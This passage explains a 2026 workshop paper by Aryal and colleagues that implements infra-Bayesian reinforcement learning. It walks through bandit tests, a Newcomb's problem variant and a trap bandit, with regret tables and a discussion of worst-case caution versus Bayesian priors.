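In a 2026 workshop paper, Aryal and colleagues presented a program that they describe as the first proof of concept for infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning. Its code is public, and it handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no states. The sets in the theory are infinite, but the worst case always occurs at a corner, so the program stores only the corners. The update never creates new corners, so the list doesn't grow. In a bandit problem, the only other data the program needs to store are how often it has pulled each arm and how often it was rewarded.

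To check the program, Aryal and colleagues gave it a set with a single member and compared it with a Bayesian agent that had the same prior. The two agents behaved identically in four two-armed bandit problems.

Another test used two arms with the same ranges as the buttons above, 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.8, and let the probabilities change every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second arm, which loses at most 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 per round compared with the better arm. A Bayesian agent that is sure the first arm is better can lose 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 per round. This comparison favors the infra-Bayesian agent, because each Bayesian agent in the test was certain of one extreme case. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also pull the second arm.

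In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. The chance of a one-boxing forecast is again *q* = *p* × (2α − 1) + (1 − α), where *p* is the agent's probability of one-boxing and the predictor's accuracy α ranges from 0.5, which is pure guessing, to 1. The agent gets $10 whenever the forecast is one-boxing and another $1 whenever it takes both boxes, so its expected reward is

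10*q* + (1 − *p*) = 11 − 10α + *p* × (20α − 11)

The last bracket is zero at α = 0.55. Above that accuracy, the reward rises with *p*, so the agent should always one-box; below it, the agent should always two-box. At exactly 0.55, every policy earns $5.50. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the program chose the best policy and earned the corresponding reward at each accuracy.

The agent learned nothing in this test, since it knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start. The program evaluated the formula for a grid of policies and picked the one with the largest result, as would any agent that ranks policies by expected reward and has the same information. Including stochastic policies in the grid made no difference, because the reward is linear in *p*, so its maximum is at one end. Aryal and colleagues report that the program also finds the best policy in Death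 in Damascus and a coordination game, and that some of these problems require randomizing.

Randomizing would also matter in Newcomb's problem if the agent knew only that the predictor's accuracy α was between 0.5 and 1. One-boxing would guarantee $5, two-boxing would guarantee $1, and choosing between them by a fair coin toss would earn $5.50 whatever the accuracy. The worst-case rule would therefore choose the coin toss, while an agent restricted to deterministic policies would one-box.

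The *trap bandit* is the test in which the agent does learn. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world is either safe or risky, and in a risky world the better arm also has a small chance of losing the agent 1,000. The Bayesian agents start with a definite probability that the world is risky. The infra-Bayesian agent has no such probability and considers the worse of the two possibilities. One kind of Bayesian agent always pulls the arm with the highest expected reward ("greedy"), and the other uses Thompson sampling, drawing a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acting as if it were true.

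| Worlds that are risky | Agent and its prior for "risky" | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian, none | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling, 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling, 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
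| 1% | Infra-Bayesian, none | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian, 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling, 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

When most worlds are risky, the infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a greedy Bayesian with the correct prior, and far better than one that is almost sure the world is safe. When most worlds are safe, its median regret is about a hundred times that of the greedy Bayesian.

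The regrets match runs of 100 pulls with a 1 percent chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm. That arm's average reward is then 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 per pull, which is 9.6 less than the other arm's. A median regret of 9.6 therefore means that the infra-Bayesian agent pulled the trapped arm once. In a safe world, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to the regret, so a regret of 39.6 means that the agent pulled the worse arm 99 times out of 100, avoiding the better arm after finding out that it gave the higher reward.

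This caution raises average regret even when the catastrophes are counted. If 1 percent of worlds are risky, always pulling the better arm gives an average regret of 0.01 × 960 = 9.6, while always pulling the worse arm gives 0.99 × 40 = 39.6. The Bayesian's failure in the risky worlds also depends on an extreme prior. A greedy agent that knows which arm gives the higher reward avoids that arm once it assigns the risky world a probability above 4 percent. In this test, then, the worst-case rule protects against a badly wrong prior but adds a lot of regret when the danger is rare.

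Aryal and colleagues measure regret against an agent that knows the true world. By Appel and Kosoy's standard, the cautious agent has almost no regret in either kind of world, because 0.3 per pull is the most an agent can guarantee without knowing whether the better arm is trapped.

Aryal and colleagues say that the program cannot yet handle large classes of hypotheses, continuous states or neural networks, and that some work on multi-step decisions is under way. Their experiments also don't test whether an infra-Bayesian agent can discover from experience that something is predicting it, because the trap bandit has no predictor and the Newcomb agent has nothing to learn.
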